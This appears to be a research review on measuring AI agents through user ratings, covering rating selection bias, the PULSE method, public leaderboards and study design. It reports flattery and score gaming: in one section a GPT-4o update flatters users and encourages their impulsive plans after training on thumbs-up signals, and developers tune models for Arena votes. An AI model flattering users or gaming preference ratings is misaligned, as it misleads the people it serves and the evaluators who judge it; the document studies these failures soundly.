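B: 700 × 0.05 = 35 good ratings and 300 × 0.02 = 6 bad ones (85% good)

Agent B looks much better, and would still look better with a million users. Assigning the agents at random does not remove this bias, which arises afterwards, when users decide whether to give a rating.

Chen and colleagues compared rated and unrated sessions on 15 features. The only sizeable difference was that users sent more messages in rated sessions. A randomly chosen rated session would have more messages than a randomly chosen unrated one about two times in three. Signs of failure and frustration were about equally common in both, so they think users who left no rating probably had similar problems. This is reassuring, but the comparison covers only what a log can record. A user who tries the finished code, finds it useless and leaves without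 saying so may look the same in the log as one who was happy with it.

Users' choice of tasks can also distort comparisons, as it did when developers in METR's study withheld work they did not want to do without AI. If people give their hardest tasks to the agent they trust most, that agent may get lower ratings because its tasks are harder. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning a version of the agent to each new conversation.

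### Filling in the missing ratings

PULSE is a method that uses unrated sessions to estimate user satisfaction more precisely. Its data came from OpenHands, an open-source agent that people used through a website. Each time the agent stopped, users saw a prompt in the chat window to rate its performance from one to five stars. The researchers averaged the ratings within each session. They collected more than 36,000 sessions from 15,000 users. Users rated 1,747 of these sessions, and the average rating was 4.07.

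They then trained a statistical model to predict a session's rating from the 15 features. Some of these describe the user, such as the mood of their messages. Others describe the agent's mistakes, such as ignoring an instruction, or signs of progress, such as sending code to the project's shared repository. For each version of the agent, PULSE estimates average satisfaction as

average real rating + λ × (average prediction for unrated sessions − average prediction for rated sessions)

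The part in brackets estimates whether the rated sessions happened to go better or worse than the rest. The number λ determines how far to correct for this, and it is close to zero if the predictions are poor. For example, imagine that 150 rated sessions average 4.1 stars, and that the model predicts 4.0 for them but only 3.8 for thousands of unrated ones. The rated sessions were probably better than usual. With λ = 0.5, the estimate becomes

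4.1 + 0.5 × (3.8 − 4.0) = 4.0

The researchers do this for both versions and subtract one estimate from the other. If the model predicts half a star too low for every session, the estimates are unaffected because the error cancels inside the brackets. But the method assumes that rated and unrated sessions come from the same population, and non-response can break that assumption.

Each test ran for two or three weeks, with at least 150 ratings per version:

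| Change to the agent | Effect on satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 in place of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.9% higher |
| GPT-5 in place of Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.8% lower |
| Showing users the agent's plan | 3.1% higher |
| Summarising earlier work after 80 steps instead of 120, to save money | no clear change |

In the first of these tests, the real ratings alone gave a 95% confidence interval from −4.0% to 11.8%, which includes zero. Adding the predictions narrowed it to between 2.0% and 8.1%. Across the four tests, the intervals shrank by 39.5% on average.

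That is more than the predictions should be able to achieve. When unrated sessions greatly outnumber rated ones, the formula multiplies the width of the interval by about √(1 − *r*²), where *r* is the correlation between predicted and real ratings. The model behind these results had a correlation of 0.29, which gives

√(1 − 0.29²) = 0.96

The intervals should therefore have shrunk by about 4%. A 40% reduction would require a correlation of about 0.8. Chen and colleagues explain that the gain varies with how well the model predicts the ratings in each test, but it would have to predict far better in these tests than it did overall. A model can appear to do so if it was trained on the ratings it is predicting, which makes the intervals too narrow. The advantage of Claude Sonnet 4 over its predecessor and the benefit of showing a plan both became significant only when the predictions were added,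 so they are less certain than they look.

Even a correct interval would describe user satisfaction rather than capability. In the earlier example of a charming agent that outscored a more capable one, PULSE would still rank the charming agent first and would measure its lead more precisely. The prediction model is trained on users' ratings, so it also predicts high ratings for whatever users rate highly.

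The ratings did contain some information about the work. Satisfaction was slightly higher when someone had sent code to the shared repository (a correlation of 0.12). The researchers also read 20 sessions with low ratings and found that users were often frustrated by the agent's repeated failures, such as tests that would not pass.

User ratings and benchmarks differed most in how they compared GPT-5 with Claude Sonnet 4 when the task was writing programs from scratch. GPT-5 was 19.0% ahead on the benchmark but 17.9% behind in users' ratings. GPT-5 was well ahead on both measures when the task was repairing a project's automatic checks.

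Chen and colleagues report a weak negative overall correlation between benchmark scores and user ratings, given as −0.18 in one place and −0.11 in another, but the seven pairs of figures they print give about +0.3. With so few pairs, some based on as few as 35 ratings, the true correlation could easily be positive or negative. The data show that benchmarks and ratings can disagree about particular tasks, but not that higher benchmark scores generally go with lower ratings.

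### High ratings for work that needs fixing

Ratings can average more than 4 out of 5 even when nearly everyone answers, though the average of 4.07 stars might partly reflect which users chose to answer. *KOLAB* (Hayati, Setiani and colleagues, 2026) recorded 50 professionals, including architects, lawyers and musicians, as they did their own work with Anthropic's Claude and sometimes other AI tools. The participants were paid and rated most of the 508 steps in their work from 1 to 5. The average was 4.3 for both output quality and the experience of collaborating, and more than half of the ratings were 5.

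Participants used 65.9% of 692 pieces of AI output unchanged, modified 19.1% and rejected 15.0%. A draft that needs editing can still save hours, which may explain why people gave such high ratings even though they changed or discarded a third of the output. Lawyers modified 41% of the output they received, about twice as much as any other group, possibly because they tend to edit any draft. The high ratings make agents harder to compare, because a user who has already given one agent a 5 cannot rate a better one higher.

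Rating each step separately can reveal failures that a single score for the session would hide. A sound designer gave Claude the lowest score for both quality and collaboration on a step where it ran out of time analysing a video, but found it more useful later for small jobs such as finding a sound effect. Users can evidently also tell some qualities apart when asked about them one at a time. An architect rated collaboration on one step at 4 overall, but gave 5 for how well the agent understood the task and 2 for how smoothly the interaction went.

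However, participants gave these ratings after the session, when they knew how the later steps had gone, so outcome bias could have affected the rating of an early step even though the question on the form was about that step alone.

Hayati and colleagues also tested whether AI models could predict the ratings from the recordings. Always guessing 5 produced a smaller average error than any of the models. GPT-6 Astra ranked the steps most accurately, with a correlation of 0.38 for collaboration. By the formula above, a correlation of that size would narrow a confidence interval by only about 7%.

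People new to agents may rate them especially generously. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people who had never used an agent try two commercial ones, Manus and OpenAI's Operator. Each person had 20 minutes for each of two tasks, drawn from planning a holiday, making slides and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. They then completed the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100.

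Average scores ranged from 69.2 to 90.6, depending on the agent and the task. Shome and colleagues describe the participants as "impressed and charitable" even when they could not complete the task. Manus received the highest score, for making slides, but almost nobody was willing to present the slides without editing them. The questionnaire measures how easy a product is to use, so the score may be accurate, but it does not measure the quality of the slides.

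The researchers also found serious usability problems. People did not know what the agents could do, struggled to steer them and could not keep up with their long progress reports. The agents acted as if users trusted them, and often failed to recognise their own limits. Of the 31 participants, 14 encountered at least one operational error. Operator often froze without an error message, and many users did not realise that it had failed. They suspected the website, their computer's security settings or themselves. One put the trouble down to "my own ignorance of the platform".

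Users cannot mark an agent down for a failure they do not notice. Their reaction also fits the earlier suggestion that people blame themselves when they can't tell what went wrong. Novelty probably explains some of the generosity, as Shome and colleagues acknowledge, and politeness towards the interviewer may explain some too. Both agents are out of date, so the number of errors is a poor guide to current products.

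### Public leaderboards

Arena's leaderboards avoid some of these problems because voters compare two anonymous answers to the same request. But voters can still choose a wrong answer. Surge AI, a data company with a commercial interest in other ways of evaluating models, describes a vote in which the winning answer included the false claim that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area. This single example doesn't show how often voters choose wrong answers.

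With length as the only feature, the style correction by Li and colleagues turns the Bradley-Terry model into

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + *γ* × (difference in length)

The model estimates *γ*, the value of extra length, from the votes. If A leads B by 30 points before the correction and its longer answers are worth 40 points, A trails by 10 points after it. When LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, applied the full correction to difficult requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place with a version of ChatGPT, and Llama 3.1 405B rose to third.

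Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard that also corrects for loading time, because voters may favour the faster model. Its chat window encourages users to continue with the model they chose, which gives them a reason to choose carefully. Corrections like these can remove only influences that someone has measured, and none of them would have caught the mistake about the cake pan.

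Developers can also influence the rankings by choosing which models to enter. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had tested many unreleased versions on Arena and could then publish only the best. It counted 27 private versions that Meta tested shortly before releasing Llama 4.

The highest of several scores is likely to be inflated by luck. If all 27 versions were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, which roughly matches the margins of error in Singh and colleagues' own tests, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. A 20-point lead on Arena's scale means winning about 53% of votes. That is a small advantage, but it can move a model up several places in the ranking where models are close together.

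To test this on the real leaderboard, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. But a developer who publishes only the higher score benefits from that noise.

The two sides also disagree about how large the benefit is. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena objected that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain shrinks as new votes arrive. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, and several of the critics worked at Cohere, which enters its own models. Arena is right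 that new votes reduce the gain. In the example above, if the winning version collects as many new votes as it already had, its undeserved lead falls from 20 points to 10.

In May 2025 the company, then called LMArena, adopted a policy that allows private testing but labels a score "provisional" if the developer tested more than ten versions at once (LMArena, 2025). The label stays until the model has received 2,000 new votes. A developer who tests exactly ten versions avoids the label, although the best of ten equally good versions would start about 15 points too high in the same example. The company also promised to publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard so that others can check the rankings.

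New votes will not correct the ranking of a model that wins votes for the wrong reasons. Arena argues that private testing helps developers find their best models. This is true if votes measure what users need. In April 2025, Arena disclosed that Meta's Llama 4 Maverick entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the publicly available version separately and said Meta should have made the difference clearer.

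Training on data from the leaderboard may have a similar effect. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little. Arena points out that an AI judge scores ArenaHard, so the experiment does not directly measure how human voters would respond.

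*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes from such problems that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical requests. The evidence only partly supports this. Private testing would inflate scores on any noisy test, even one with an answer key, so it isn't evidence that leaderboards measure persuasiveness. The claim about typical requests is better supported, because a vote on a short exchange is weak evidence of how a model will handle a week-long project.

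### The GPT-4o update

Using ratings both to train a model and to approve it for release can make the model sycophantic, as OpenAI found in April 2025. It withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, within days for this reason. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

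OpenAI trains its models by scoring their answers with several reward signals, which cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. This seemed reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But a new signal reduces the influence of the others. Take a frank answer that scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on users' approval, and a flattering one that scores 0.6 and 0.9. If only the main signal counts, the frank answer wins. If each signal has half the weight, the scores become

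frank: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70

flattering: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75

Training would then favour flattery, although nobody had chosen this. The numbers are invented, but OpenAI believes something like this happened. It says the changes together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, none of which specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also gave it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their choices between answers and how much they used it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they did not specifically identify sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite these concerns because the test results and user data were favourable.

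The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The small user test was a weak check on the training because both relied partly on the same kind of rating. If the model had learned to win approval by agreeing with people, that would have looked like an improvement in the test. The testers' impressions were vague, but they were more independent evidence.

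It is less clear how much of the problem the thumbs data caused. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that several changes may have contributed, including better use of memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so generally. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, given that people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated supportive replies more highly, but its account does not include a test with only the thumbs signal removed, which would have helped separate the causes.

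OpenAI said that it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even when user tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before release. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, and in it the company promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That should help with flattery that users grow tired of but will not help with flattery they continue to enjoy, so the separate tests for sycophancy are probably the more important change.

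## How to design a study that separates performance from experience

A strong study, unlike OpenAI's user test of the GPT-4o update, measures the agent's performance without relying on users' opinions. It also keeps luck and reputation from affecting the opinions it does collect. Eight design choices help with this, but each has drawbacks, and few studies need all eight.

### Score the agent's work without asking the user

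Before anyone uses the agent, researchers should decide what good work means for the task and write down how they will score it. For a quiz, the score can be the share of correct answers. For a travel booking, it can be the number of the traveller's requirements that the booking meets. An agent's charm doesn't directly raise such a score, so this keeps halo effects out of the measure of performance. However, the standard takes work to write and may leave out things that matter to the user.

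*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) presents a framework called HALIE for choosing measures. It sorts them by whether they concern the finished work or the process, whether the user or an outsider judges, and whether they capture quality or preference. For example, an outsider who checks a summary against its source is judging the quality of finished work, while a user who rates how much they enjoyed writing is reporting a preference about the process.

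The researchers tried the framework on five tasks with four language models that are now long out of date. In a quiz with 342 people, users' ratings matched their scores. People helped by TextDavinci, an early OpenAI model, got 69% of answers right, compared with 48% to 54% for the other three models, and also rated it the most helpful. Each person answered half of the questions without a model, which is a useful control for what they already knew.

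Ratings matched performance less closely for crosswords. Across five puzzles, 350 people rated TextDavinci the most helpful model, but it led to significantly more accurate answers on only one puzzle. On another, its users did significantly worse and still found it more helpful. Lee and colleagues suggest that users found its fluent, confident answers helpful even when they were wrong.

Outside judges can miss things too. In a different HALIE task, 39 people corrected summaries that the models had drafted. They found TextDavinci the most helpful and changed about 12 words per summary, compared with 16 for a smaller model called TextBabbage. Yet outside judges found 89% of TextBabbage's drafts consistent with the source, and only 65% of TextDavinci's. TextBabbage copied long stretches of the source, which keeps a summary consistent but doesn't necessarily make it a good draft. The judges did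 no editing, so they couldn't know how much work each draft caused. A study of a writing assistant should therefore score both the draft and the edited text, and record the editing time.

### Assign agents and tasks at random

A computer should randomly assign each person an agent and a task, so that neither agent gets harder tasks or more generous users except by chance. This makes the study somewhat less realistic, since people normally choose their own tools and learn which tasks each one suits.

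It often helps to have everyone use both agents, because a harsh user then marks both of them down and the harshness cancels out. If *r* is the correlation between the ratings that one person gives the two agents, the saving is

users needed with one agent each = users needed with both agents × 2 / (1 − *r*)

With a correlation of 0.4, 300 people who rate both agents give as precise a comparison as 1,000 people who rate one each.

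Researchers then have to balance the order, so that half of the users start with each agent. This spreads practice and fatigue evenly, but it does not stop people from judging the second agent against the first, as Moradinezhad and Solovey's participants seem to have done. The ratings of two agents may therefore differ more in such a study than they would among customers who only ever use one. Researchers can check for this by comparing only each person's rating of the first agent they used, although this makes the margin of error much wider.

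### Hide the agent's name and reputation

Hiding the agent's name, as the Hanabi researchers did, keeps users from judging it by its reputation. *HAL* (2026), a study of training that makes chatbots sound more human, used an interface that looked the same whichever two models the computer picked to compare. Participants also played an invented clinician, which protected their privacy and made the conversations more alike, but meant they had no problem of their own for the chatbot to solve.

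A company needs to show the name if it wants to know how customers will react to the branded product. If it shows the name to only a random half of users, the difference between the two halves' ratings is the effect of the name. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), 285 participants rated advice in the style of an AI system, an expert or a peer, with no label, a correct label or a wrong one. Wrong labels make it possible to separate the effect of the label from the effect of the writing style, which normally go together. They also deceive participants, so researchers have to explain the deception afterwards.

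Users may still guess which agent they have from its style, so researchers should ask them at the end which one they thought it was. Even when nothing is hidden, participants may not believe what they are told. Maier and colleagues promised participants that their study of donation advice involved no deception, but only 64% of those with a human adviser believed that the adviser was human. The main results were the same among those who did believe it. That is reassuring, but an unusually articulate adviser may have been easier to mistake for a machine, so leaving out the doubters could also leave out some of the best human advisers.

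### Control the advice or the outcome

Good advice from an ordinary agent tends to produce good outcomes, so a correlation between outcomes and ratings is not evidence of bias. Researchers can address this by scripting the agent to give everyone the same advice, as Gurney and colleagues did with their scouting robot. Scripting also lets researchers decide how often the agent is wrong. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), for example, participants received good advice in three of six cases and poor advice in the other three.

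A script alone does not isolate the effect of outcomes on ratings, because users still make their own choices, and those who choose well may differ from the rest in other ways. To measure outcome bias directly, researchers have to assign outcomes at random, as Baron and Hershey did with their surgical cases. Users must also know that the agent could not have foreseen a bad outcome. Otherwise, a traveller whose airline cancels a flight might reasonably blame the agent for choosing that airline.

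Both methods make a study less realistic. A scripted agent cannot answer an unexpected question, which limits it to short tasks with few choices. Random outcomes usually require a simulation, and people may care less about a simulated failure than a real one. The size of the bias may also differ outside the laboratory. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias in acute unplanned medical care* found outcome bias in doctors' judgements of short written cases, and suggested that fuller records could make it worse. A doctor who knows that a patient did badly may search the file for warning signs that meant little at the time.

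### Collect ratings before and after the outcome

Users should rate the agent when it delivers its work, and again when they know how the task turned out. The first rating cannot contain outcome bias, because there is no outcome yet. If the researchers assign outcomes at random, the difference between the later ratings from users who got good outcomes and those who got bad ones shows how much the outcome affected the ratings.

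There is only weak evidence that the early rating also protects the later one by committing people to an opinion before they can be swayed. In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń had people judge a farmer who spent the flood-protection budget on her workers' kitchens. In one version no flood came, and in the other a flood killed a worker and two children. People blamed the farmer more after the flood, by 0.70 standard deviations. When other participants estimated the risk of a flood before learning the ending, the gap was 0.56, but the reduction could easily be due to chance. In a second story, about a driver speeding through a junction, the gap was if anything larger among people who had estimated the risk first.

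These participants estimated the risk early but did not judge the farmer early, so an early rating of an agent might influence the later rating more than an early risk estimate would. But users might simply repeat their first rating, as many of Baron and Hershey's students did, and so seem less affected by the outcome than they would otherwise have been. Researchers can have a random half of users skip the early rating to see whether it changes the later one.

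An early rating also misses failures that appear late. A programmer may be pleased with code that breaks a month later, and a traveller may not notice that a hotel booking is for the wrong night until they arrive. In these cases the later rating is better informed, so researchers need both early and late ratings.

### Use judges who do not know the outcome

Many tasks have no answer key, so someone has to judge the quality of the advice. Expert judges are less likely than users to mistake confidence for accuracy, but they are still prone to outcome bias. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025) tested 62 experienced doctors who supervise trainees. Each read six cases in which a trainee settled on one diagnosis without considering another that was also likely. In one case, the trainee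 treated a breathless patient for pneumonia and did not test for a blood clot in the lung. The two versions of this case differed only at the end, where the patient either recovered or turned out to have the clot.

Every supervisor read three cases with good endings and three with bad ones, and the researchers varied which cases ended well. The trainees scored 6.26 out of 10 on average when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient did not. The pass mark in the Netherlands is 6, so on average the same reasoning passed only when the patient recovered.

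Asking the supervisors to reflect did not correct their bias. They wrote detailed feedback and then scored the trainees again, but the scores hardly changed. Because 97% of their comments concerned the trainee's reasoning and not the result, an evaluator who read them might have concluded that the supervisors had ignored the outcome.

Warning raters about the effect of knowing the outcome is easier than hiding it, but less dependable. *Debiasing the Outcome Effect* (2002) tested several instructions on people evaluating an auditor who had failed to detect a fraud. A simple warning was only weakly effective. Instructions worked significantly better when they stressed that using the outcome was an error of reasoning, or that the evaluation was a serious matter.

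Telling judges the odds also helps. When Kneer and Skoczeń told people that an expert had put the risk of a flood at 5%, the outcome no longer had a significant effect on how negligent the farmer seemed. It still affected how much they blamed her, by 0.38 standard deviations, and more than half of them rated the risk higher than the expert had. Describing both possible outcomes before saying which one happened roughly halved the effect on blame, from 0.94 to 0.48. These methods are worth using when judges can't avoid learning the outcome, for instance from the news. Hiding the outcome is better when possible, because then it can't influence their judgment.

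Researchers also have to decide whether judges should see cases separately or side by side, and the evidence conflicts. In Kneer and Skoczeń's study, people who saw the lucky and unlucky farmers together mostly blamed them equally. But Sezer, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming the outcome bias*, found that people gave outcomes *more* weight when they judged two individuals together, which was the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. (Other researchers have questioned data in some papers by one of the authors, Francesca Gino. Her three co-authors on this paper told Many Co-Authors, a project that records where the data in her papers came from, that she did not collect any of it.)

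The results probably differ because the judges were comparing different things. The two farmers had done exactly the same thing, so seeing them together made it obvious that they differed only in luck. In Sezer and colleagues' experiments, one person had fair intentions and caused a bad result, while the other had selfish intentions and caused a good one. Results may get more attention because they are easier to compare than intentions. Two AI agents are more like the people in these experiments than the farmers, because they differ in their advice as well as their luck. Judges who know the outcomes should therefore probably see one record at a time.

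Judging each record separately has its own drawback. Bohnet, Geen and Bazerman (2016), in *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias*, found that people choosing job candidates relied more on group stereotypes when they assessed each candidate alone, and more on individual performance when they compared candidates. A judge who sees a single record from a famous company's agent might similarly rely on the company's reputation. Hiding the agent's name should reduce this problem.

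When users and judges disagree, the judges may be the ones who are wrong, because even a well-designed record leaves things out. Judges can read what the user typed, but they can't tell how tiring the exchange was or what the user wanted and never said. A plan with a 6 a.m. flight may look excellent to a judge who doesn't know that the traveller has a small child.

### Ask about specific acts

Survey items about specific facts that users can check, such as "The agent booked a room that I can cancel," should reduce halo effects compared with items about general impressions, such as "The agent is competent." Researchers can also compare the answers with the record of what the agent did to find out how much users noticed. Specific items take longer to write because they have to fit the task, and the answers are harder to compare across different kinds of agent.

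HALIE's test of casual conversation shows that such questions are practical. Users marked each reply that made no sense or that could have fitted almost any conversation. They judged that TextDavinci's replies made sense more often than those of an older model, Davinci (94% versus 89%), but were less often specific to what the user had said (83% versus 92%). A single rating would have hidden this trade-off. However, the study did not test whether marking individual replies reduces halo effects, and a user who likes a chatbot may still overlook its worst replies.

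Example scores can also distort answers. *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh, 2020) tested for anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number one sees. The researchers asked 77 paid raters to score replies from three simple chatbots for readability and coherence, using whatever numbers they liked. About half also saw a sample reply that the researchers had scored 100 for both qualities. Seeing the sample raised the average score from 58.9 to 72.9 when both questions were on one screen, and from 61.3 to 69.0 on separate screens.

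The sample often made raters more consistent too. For coherence on separate screens, agreement rose from 0.15 to 0.73 on a measure with a maximum of 1. Raters may have agreed more because they relied on the same example, so the rise does not necessarily mean better measurement. But raters who can use any number need some idea of the scale, so part of what Santhanam and colleagues call anchoring may be useful guidance. Their experiment cannot settle this. It also cannot show whether the number or the sample text had the effect, because the two always appeared together.

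An anchor, here a sample reply shown with a score, does not change the agents' order if it raises all their scores by the same amount. But if the sample resembles one agent's style, that agent may look closer to the ideal. Researchers can test for this by randomly assigning raters to see different samples, or the same sample with different scores, and checking whether the agents' order changes.

### Record what users do

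People may say they trust an agent and then ignore it, or the reverse. A record of their choices is easy to keep and does not depend on how they interpret a rating scale. Gurney and colleagues compared the two kinds of measure in three experiments with simulated scouting robots. Before meeting the robot, participants answered 12 questions about trust, such as whether most people are honest. The researchers then tested whether these answers or participants' first few choices better predicted how often they later followed the robot.

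The questionnaire did not significantly predict people's behaviour in two of the experiments, and in the third the relationship was the opposite of what was expected. People's early choices were better predictors. In the third experiment, which had 45 buildings, people who followed the robot's first recommendation went on to follow about 12 percentage points more of the rest than people who didn't. Those who followed its very next recommendation after its first mistake followed about 19 points more of the remaining ones. Early choices were weaker predictors in the second experiment, where a person's first choice helped a little but their behaviour over the whole first mission did not.

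The early choices had an advantage over the questionnaire in predicting the later ones because they involved the same robot and the same kind of decision. The questionnaire was designed for online shopping and asks about people in general. The study therefore gives a good reason not to use general trust questionnaires to predict reliance on an agent, but it does not show that ratings collected after using the agent would predict equally badly.

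Researchers should count good and bad recommendations separately, since two users of the scouting robot could follow the same share of its advice and still differ in how well they chose. In the sepsis study, when one version of the AI system wrongly advised against a high-quality treatment plan, the share of participants choosing the plans it had mentioned fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. A high rate of compliance in those cases would have meant that more participants rejected a good plan.

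People can also take advice into account without following it exactly, which a record of only "followed" or "ignored" would miss. The sepsis researchers therefore used a separate category for plans adjacent to those the system had mentioned. When the advice was poor, participants who chose an adjacent plan chose well more often than those who chose something else entirely.

Recording what users intend to do before they receive advice can also make a study more precise. Maier and colleagues asked people for a provisional donation before they talked to an adviser. The published statistics imply that these provisional amounts explained about 69% of the variation in final donations that the type of adviser did not. Without them, the researchers would have needed roughly three times as many people to compare the two kinds of adviser as precisely. However, stating a plan may make people more reluctant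 to abandon it.

### Two travel-booking agents

Suppose a company wants to compare two agents, A and B, that book trips. It recruits 400 people, and each plans a weekend in Lisbon with one agent and a weekend in Prague with the other. A computer decides which agent handles which city and which trip comes first, so that each of the four combinations has 100 people. The agents have neutral names and the same interface. Every trip comes with ten requirements that a computer can check, such as an arrival before 6 p.m. and a cancellable room. Users earn a small bonus for each requirement their booking meets.

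Users rate each agent from 1 to 7 as soon as it makes the booking. They do not learn how either simulated trip went until they have finished both bookings, because bad news about the first trip might affect how they rate the second agent. A coin flip then decides whether each flight leaves or the airline cancels it, and a cancellation costs the user part of the bonus. Users read in the instructions that cancellations are random and equally likely on every airline. After they learn how both trips went, they rate both agents again.

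Three travel professionals independently judge the advice in 200 of the 800 sessions. The records they read end with the booking and omit the agents' names and the users' ratings. At ten minutes a record, this takes 100 hours in total, which is probably the most expensive part of the study. Three other professionals score the same records with the outcome added, so the company can find out whether hiding it changes the scores.

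Finally, everyone books a train ticket with a scripted agent. For a random half of users, the script books the wrong date, which they discover only when they reach the station in the simulation. This shows how far ratings fall when the agent really is at fault. The table gives invented results for A and B:

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements met, out of 10 | 8.6 | 7.8 |
| Score from judges who did not know the outcome (1–7) | 5.3 | 4.8 |
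| Minutes the user spent | 16 | 9 |
| User rating before the outcome (1–7) | 5.1 | 5.6 |
| User rating after a normal flight | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| User rating after a cancelled flight | 4.5 | 5.1 |

A did the better work. Its bookings met more of the requirements, and judges who looked only at the advice also found A's better. Judging the advice separately matters because a booking also depends on the user, who may reject good suggestions.

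Users nevertheless rated B 0.5 points higher before they knew how the trips had gone, so luck in how the trips turned out cannot explain the gap. Sampling error probably doesn't explain it either, since the margin of error would be about ±0.16 if individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 and a correlation of 0.4 between agents. B's users finished in little more than half the time, so they may have preferred the faster service, which would be an advantage in user experience. The company could test this by giving some users a faster version of A.

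The cancelled flights lowered ratings by 0.8 points for A and 0.6 for B. Neither agent could have prevented the cancellations, and the users knew this, so both drops are outcome bias. The 0.2-point difference between them has a margin of error of about ±0.4 and could easily be chance. If the wrong train date lowered the scripted agent's rating by 2.4 points, users would be distinguishing fault from bad luck, though not completely. If it lowered the rating by only 0.7, ratings collected after a failure would be little help in telling whether the agent had caused it.

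These figures would also help the company interpret ratings from real customers. Suppose that airlines cancel 30% of the flights that A books and 10% of those that B books, only because A's customers travel more in winter. The average ratings would be

A: 0.7 × 5.3 + 0.3 × 4.5 = 5.06

B: 0.9 × 5.7 + 0.1 × 5.1 = 5.64

If 10% of A's flights had been cancelled, A would have averaged 5.22. Bad luck therefore accounts for only 0.16 points of B's 0.58-point lead.

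The ratings users gave the scripted agent before reaching the station are also useful. If users who had the wrong date rated it as highly as everyone else, they did not check the ticket, and early ratings of A and B may not reflect similar mistakes.

The study's main weakness is that the company wrote the requirements. Real travellers often don't mention what they want, or discover it halfway through the conversation, and B might be better at drawing this out. B would get no credit for that under either the checklist or the judging. In a smaller second study, people could plan trips they intend to take. Before starting, each traveller would privately write down what matters to them. After the trip, they would check the booking against that list and report anything that went wrong.

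## How to analyse ratings and results together

Adding the task outcome to a regression model of user ratings usually removes part of the difference between agents that the study set out to measure. An analyst may want to do this to remove outcome bias from the ratings, and then read any remaining difference as the users' judgement of the agents themselves.

### Why not to subtract the outcome

Suppose that every user gives an agent 6 after a success and 3 after a failure. Tasks succeed 80% of the time with agent A and 60% of the time with agent B, so the average ratings are

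A: 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 3 = 5.4

B: 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.8

A regression that includes the outcome compares A's successes with B's successes and A's failures with B's failures. Users gave both agents a 6 after a success and a 3 after a failure, so the 0.6-point gap between the agents' average ratings disappears. If users were assigned to agents at random, A is the better agent, and adjusting for the outcome has hidden this.

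Suppose instead that the agents are equally good but have different users. With either agent, experienced users succeed 90% of the time and novices 50%. Three-quarters of A's users are experienced, compared with a quarter of B's. As before, tasks succeed 80% of the time with A (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5) and 60% with B, and the average ratings are 5.4 and 4.8. The adjusted gap is still zero, which is correct this time. Because the averages are the same in both cases, an analyst can tell the cases apart only by knowing how users came to use A or B.

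Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, explain such problems by tracing what causes what. In the first case, the agent affects the outcome and the outcome affects the rating. The outcome is a mediator, a step on the path from cause to effect, and holding it constant blocks the effect. In the second case, users' experience is related to which agent they have and also affects how their tasks turn out. Experience is then a confound, and the analyst should adjust for that instead:

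| Gap between A's and B's ratings | A is better, similar users | Equal agents, A's users more experienced |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Adjusting for the outcome | 0 | 0 |
| Comparing users with the same experience | 0.6 | 0 |

The 0.6 in the bottom row assumes that A raises everyone's chance of success by 20 percentage points. Comparing users with the same experience gives the right answer in both cases, but only because the users don't differ in any other way. Random assignment works even if the analyst hasn't thought of every difference.

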